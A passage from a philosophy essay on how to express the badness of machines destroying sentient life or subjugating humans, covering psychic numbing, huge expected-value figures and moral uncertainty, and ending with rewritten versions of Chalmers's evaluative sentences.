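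Making the stakes clearer may not change what people want done about them. Coleman and colleagues asked participants how likely a disaster that would kill everyone in the world would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Some participants had first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. Their median answer for the world was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other participants. Yet both groups gave extinction about the same priority relative to healthcare, education and other problems. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value didn't change these priorities either.

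None of these experiments compared the effect of "bad" with that of "catastrophic", and none included questions about subjugation or the end of all sentient life. So they can't show that Chalmers's wording misleads anyone. They do suggest that a writer who thinks the lost future matters most should say so, because many readers won't think of it unprompted.

Philosophers are presumably more used to such questions, but they also have trouble with the wording. Torres invited them to take a survey of about 50 questions through Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, although nobody seems to have published the results. One reader objected that the statement that a world without humanity would, all things considered, be good could mean either that it would be better than nothing at all or that it would be better than a world with humans in it. Another noticed that a different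 statement attributed our probable extinction to "bad decisions", which someone who would welcome extinction could hardly accept. A third kept answering "neither agree nor disagree" because so many of the questions depended on unknowable facts about the future.

### Numbers that nobody can feel

Adding a number to Chalmers's sentence would make it more informative, but might not make it more moving. The psychologist Paul Slovic argues that our feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. He calls this psychic numbing, a term he took from Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic reported an experiment in which people who had just earned five dollars could give some of it to charity. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics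 about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have made people care less about Rokia.

The German philosopher Günther Anders had made a more sweeping claim after Hiroshima, that we can now bring about far more than we can imagine or feel. He called us inverted utopians, because ordinary utopians imagine a world they can't produce, whereas we can produce the end of the world but can't imagine it. A person can grieve for a friend, or for a family killed in a fire, but nobody can grieve in the same way for eight billion people. Reading out their names at one a second would take more than 250 years. Anders didn't think we should accept this limit, and he recommended exercises to stretch our moral imagination.

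If Anders is right, almost anything we say about the end of all sentient life will sound too calm, and that is hardly Chalmers's fault. But people can judge a quantity correctly without feeling it. An astronomer can know the distance to Andromeda without being able to picture it. Someone who feels no worse about eight billion deaths than about eight thousand can still know that they are a million times as many, and vote or spend money accordingly. Slovic's findings give us a reason not to use the strength of our feelings as a measure of how bad an outcome would be.

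### When large numbers overstate

Some writers go to the other extreme and describe extinction as the loss of Bostrom's 10^58 lives. This can mislead more than "bad" does, because the number looks like a measurement and a reader who sees only the number can't tell what it assumes. To accept it as the size of the loss, we have to believe that our descendants would spread across the universe, that simulated people can feel, that their lives would be good, that it is a loss if they never live, and that we can add up such losses. If each of these five claims independently had an even chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about 3%.

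Even after heavy discounting, numbers this large outweigh everything else in a calculation of expected value. Suppose a government can fund either vaccines that will certainly save a million lives or a project with one chance in 10^40 of securing those 10^58 future lives. The project's expected benefit is 10^18 lives, far more than the vaccines would save. If its chance of success is only one in 10^50, the expected benefit is still 100 million lives. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish those two probabilities from each other or from zero.

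Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that it isn't easy to justify ignoring tiny probabilities. Suppose an action is certain to save a million lives. Lowering its chance of success to 99% while multiplying the number of lives it would save by ten seems an improvement. We can repeat this change, each time reducing the chance to 99% of what it was and multiplying the number of lives by ten. After 2,000 steps the chance is less than one in 500 million, but if each step is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the final gamble is better than certainly saving a million people. To avoid this result, we have to give up transitivity or say that at some step even an enormously larger benefit can't make up for a very slightly smaller chance, and both are hard to accept.

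We can take a 1% risk of destruction seriously without solving this puzzle. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers argues that even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century would make it a good idea for at least a hundred people to think hard about it now. This modest conclusion doesn't depend on counting people who might live in computers in other galaxies.

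### When moral theories disagree

Even someone who knew exactly what would happen after the machines took over might not know which moral theory to judge it by. One proposal is to treat uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts. We multiply the value that each theory gives an outcome by our confidence in that theory and add up the results. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of this approach in their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*.

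Suppose Mia is unsure which of three moral theories is true. She compares the destruction of all sentient life with what would otherwise have happened, and counts the harm to the beings it kills as −1. The person-affecting view considers only that harm. She thinks the destruction would be 1,000 times as bad on the total view, because it would prevent so many good lives. The third theory gives suffering extra weight, and on that theory she thinks the destruction would be an improvement. The numbers are invented.

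| Theory | Mia's confidence | Value on her first scale | Value on her second scale | Value if the stakes are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting view | 50% | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total view | 30% | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1 |
| Extra weight for suffering | 20% | +500 | +2,000 | +1 |
| **Expected value** | | **−200.5** | **+99.5** | **−0.6** |

The destruction is very bad on Mia's first scale and good on her second, although she is no more confident than before that suffering deserves extra weight. She has only changed how she compares a unit of value on that theory with a unit on the others, and it is hard to see what could make either comparison correct. If one judge marks a diving competition out of 10 and another marks it out of 100, we can convert the scores because we know the maximum. We can't do this with the total view, which has no maximum because we can always imagine a world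 with more happy people.

One way to avoid the problem, shown in the last column, is to adjust the scales so that the choice is equally important on every theory. The destruction then counts as bad, because Mia is 80% confident in theories on which it is bad. But this ignores the size of the loss on the total view. A theory that implies the destruction is a thousand times worse than the deaths alone gets no more influence than if it implied the destruction was only slightly bad.

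Crisp's suggestion that no amount of good could make up for an hour of torture is even harder to fit in. If we represent such torture by an infinite negative number, even a one-in-a-billion chance that he is right will outweigh every finite consideration, so tiny probabilities again decide the verdict. Error theory causes less trouble. If nothing is good or bad, there is nothing to weigh on either side, so Mia's doubts about whether anything matters needn't change her verdict.

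The problem of comparing theories has no generally accepted solution, so Mia would do better to report her opinions separately than to give the destruction a value of −200.5. She can say that she is 80% confident in theories on which it would be worse than the alternative, that on one of them it would be enormously worse, and that she gives a 20% chance to a theory on which it would be better. People with different opinions can then see where they disagree with her.

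### Chalmers's sentences rewritten

To state either of Chalmers's judgements more fully, we need to say who the outcome would be bad for, in what respect, how bad it would be and how sure we are. Here is a fuller version of "Destroying all sentient life would be bad":

The destruction of all sentient life by machines would almost certainly be terrible for the billions of people, and any animals, with good lives ahead of them, because they would lose those lives and might suffer first. It would very probably also be bad overall from a neutral standpoint. If most of the future lives it prevented would have been good, and if their absence counts as a loss, it would be far worse than the deaths alone. Thoughtful people disagree about both conditions.

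"Almost certainly" allows for the small chance that Epicurus was right and death harms nobody. "Very probably" is weaker, because the neutral verdict also depends on how much suffering the future would have contained and whether happiness could have made up for it.

"The subjugation of humans by machines would be at least subjectively bad" needs a longer replacement, because the outcome itself is less definite:

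Subjugation by machines would very probably be bad for humans, who would lose their freedom and their say in how they live. The loss might be modest for people the machines treated well, but permanent torment would be worse than extinction. The loss of freedom would probably also be bad from a neutral standpoint, but whether the whole outcome would be bad depends on what the machines gained and whether their gains count. Anyone who knowingly imposed such rule on us without our consent would very probably wrong us, even if the outcome was good.

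Here "very probably" replaces "almost certainly" because a hedonist would see no loss in a contented life under the machines. A reader who is sure hedonism is false could say "almost certainly".

Both versions are too long for a list of examples, and Chalmers could fairly say that they would have distracted from his argument. But he could have told his readers more in a few words, for example that destroying all sentient life would be "terrible for its victims and probably worse for what it prevented", and that subjugation would be "subjectively bad, possibly worse than extinction, and probably objectively bad in at least one respect".
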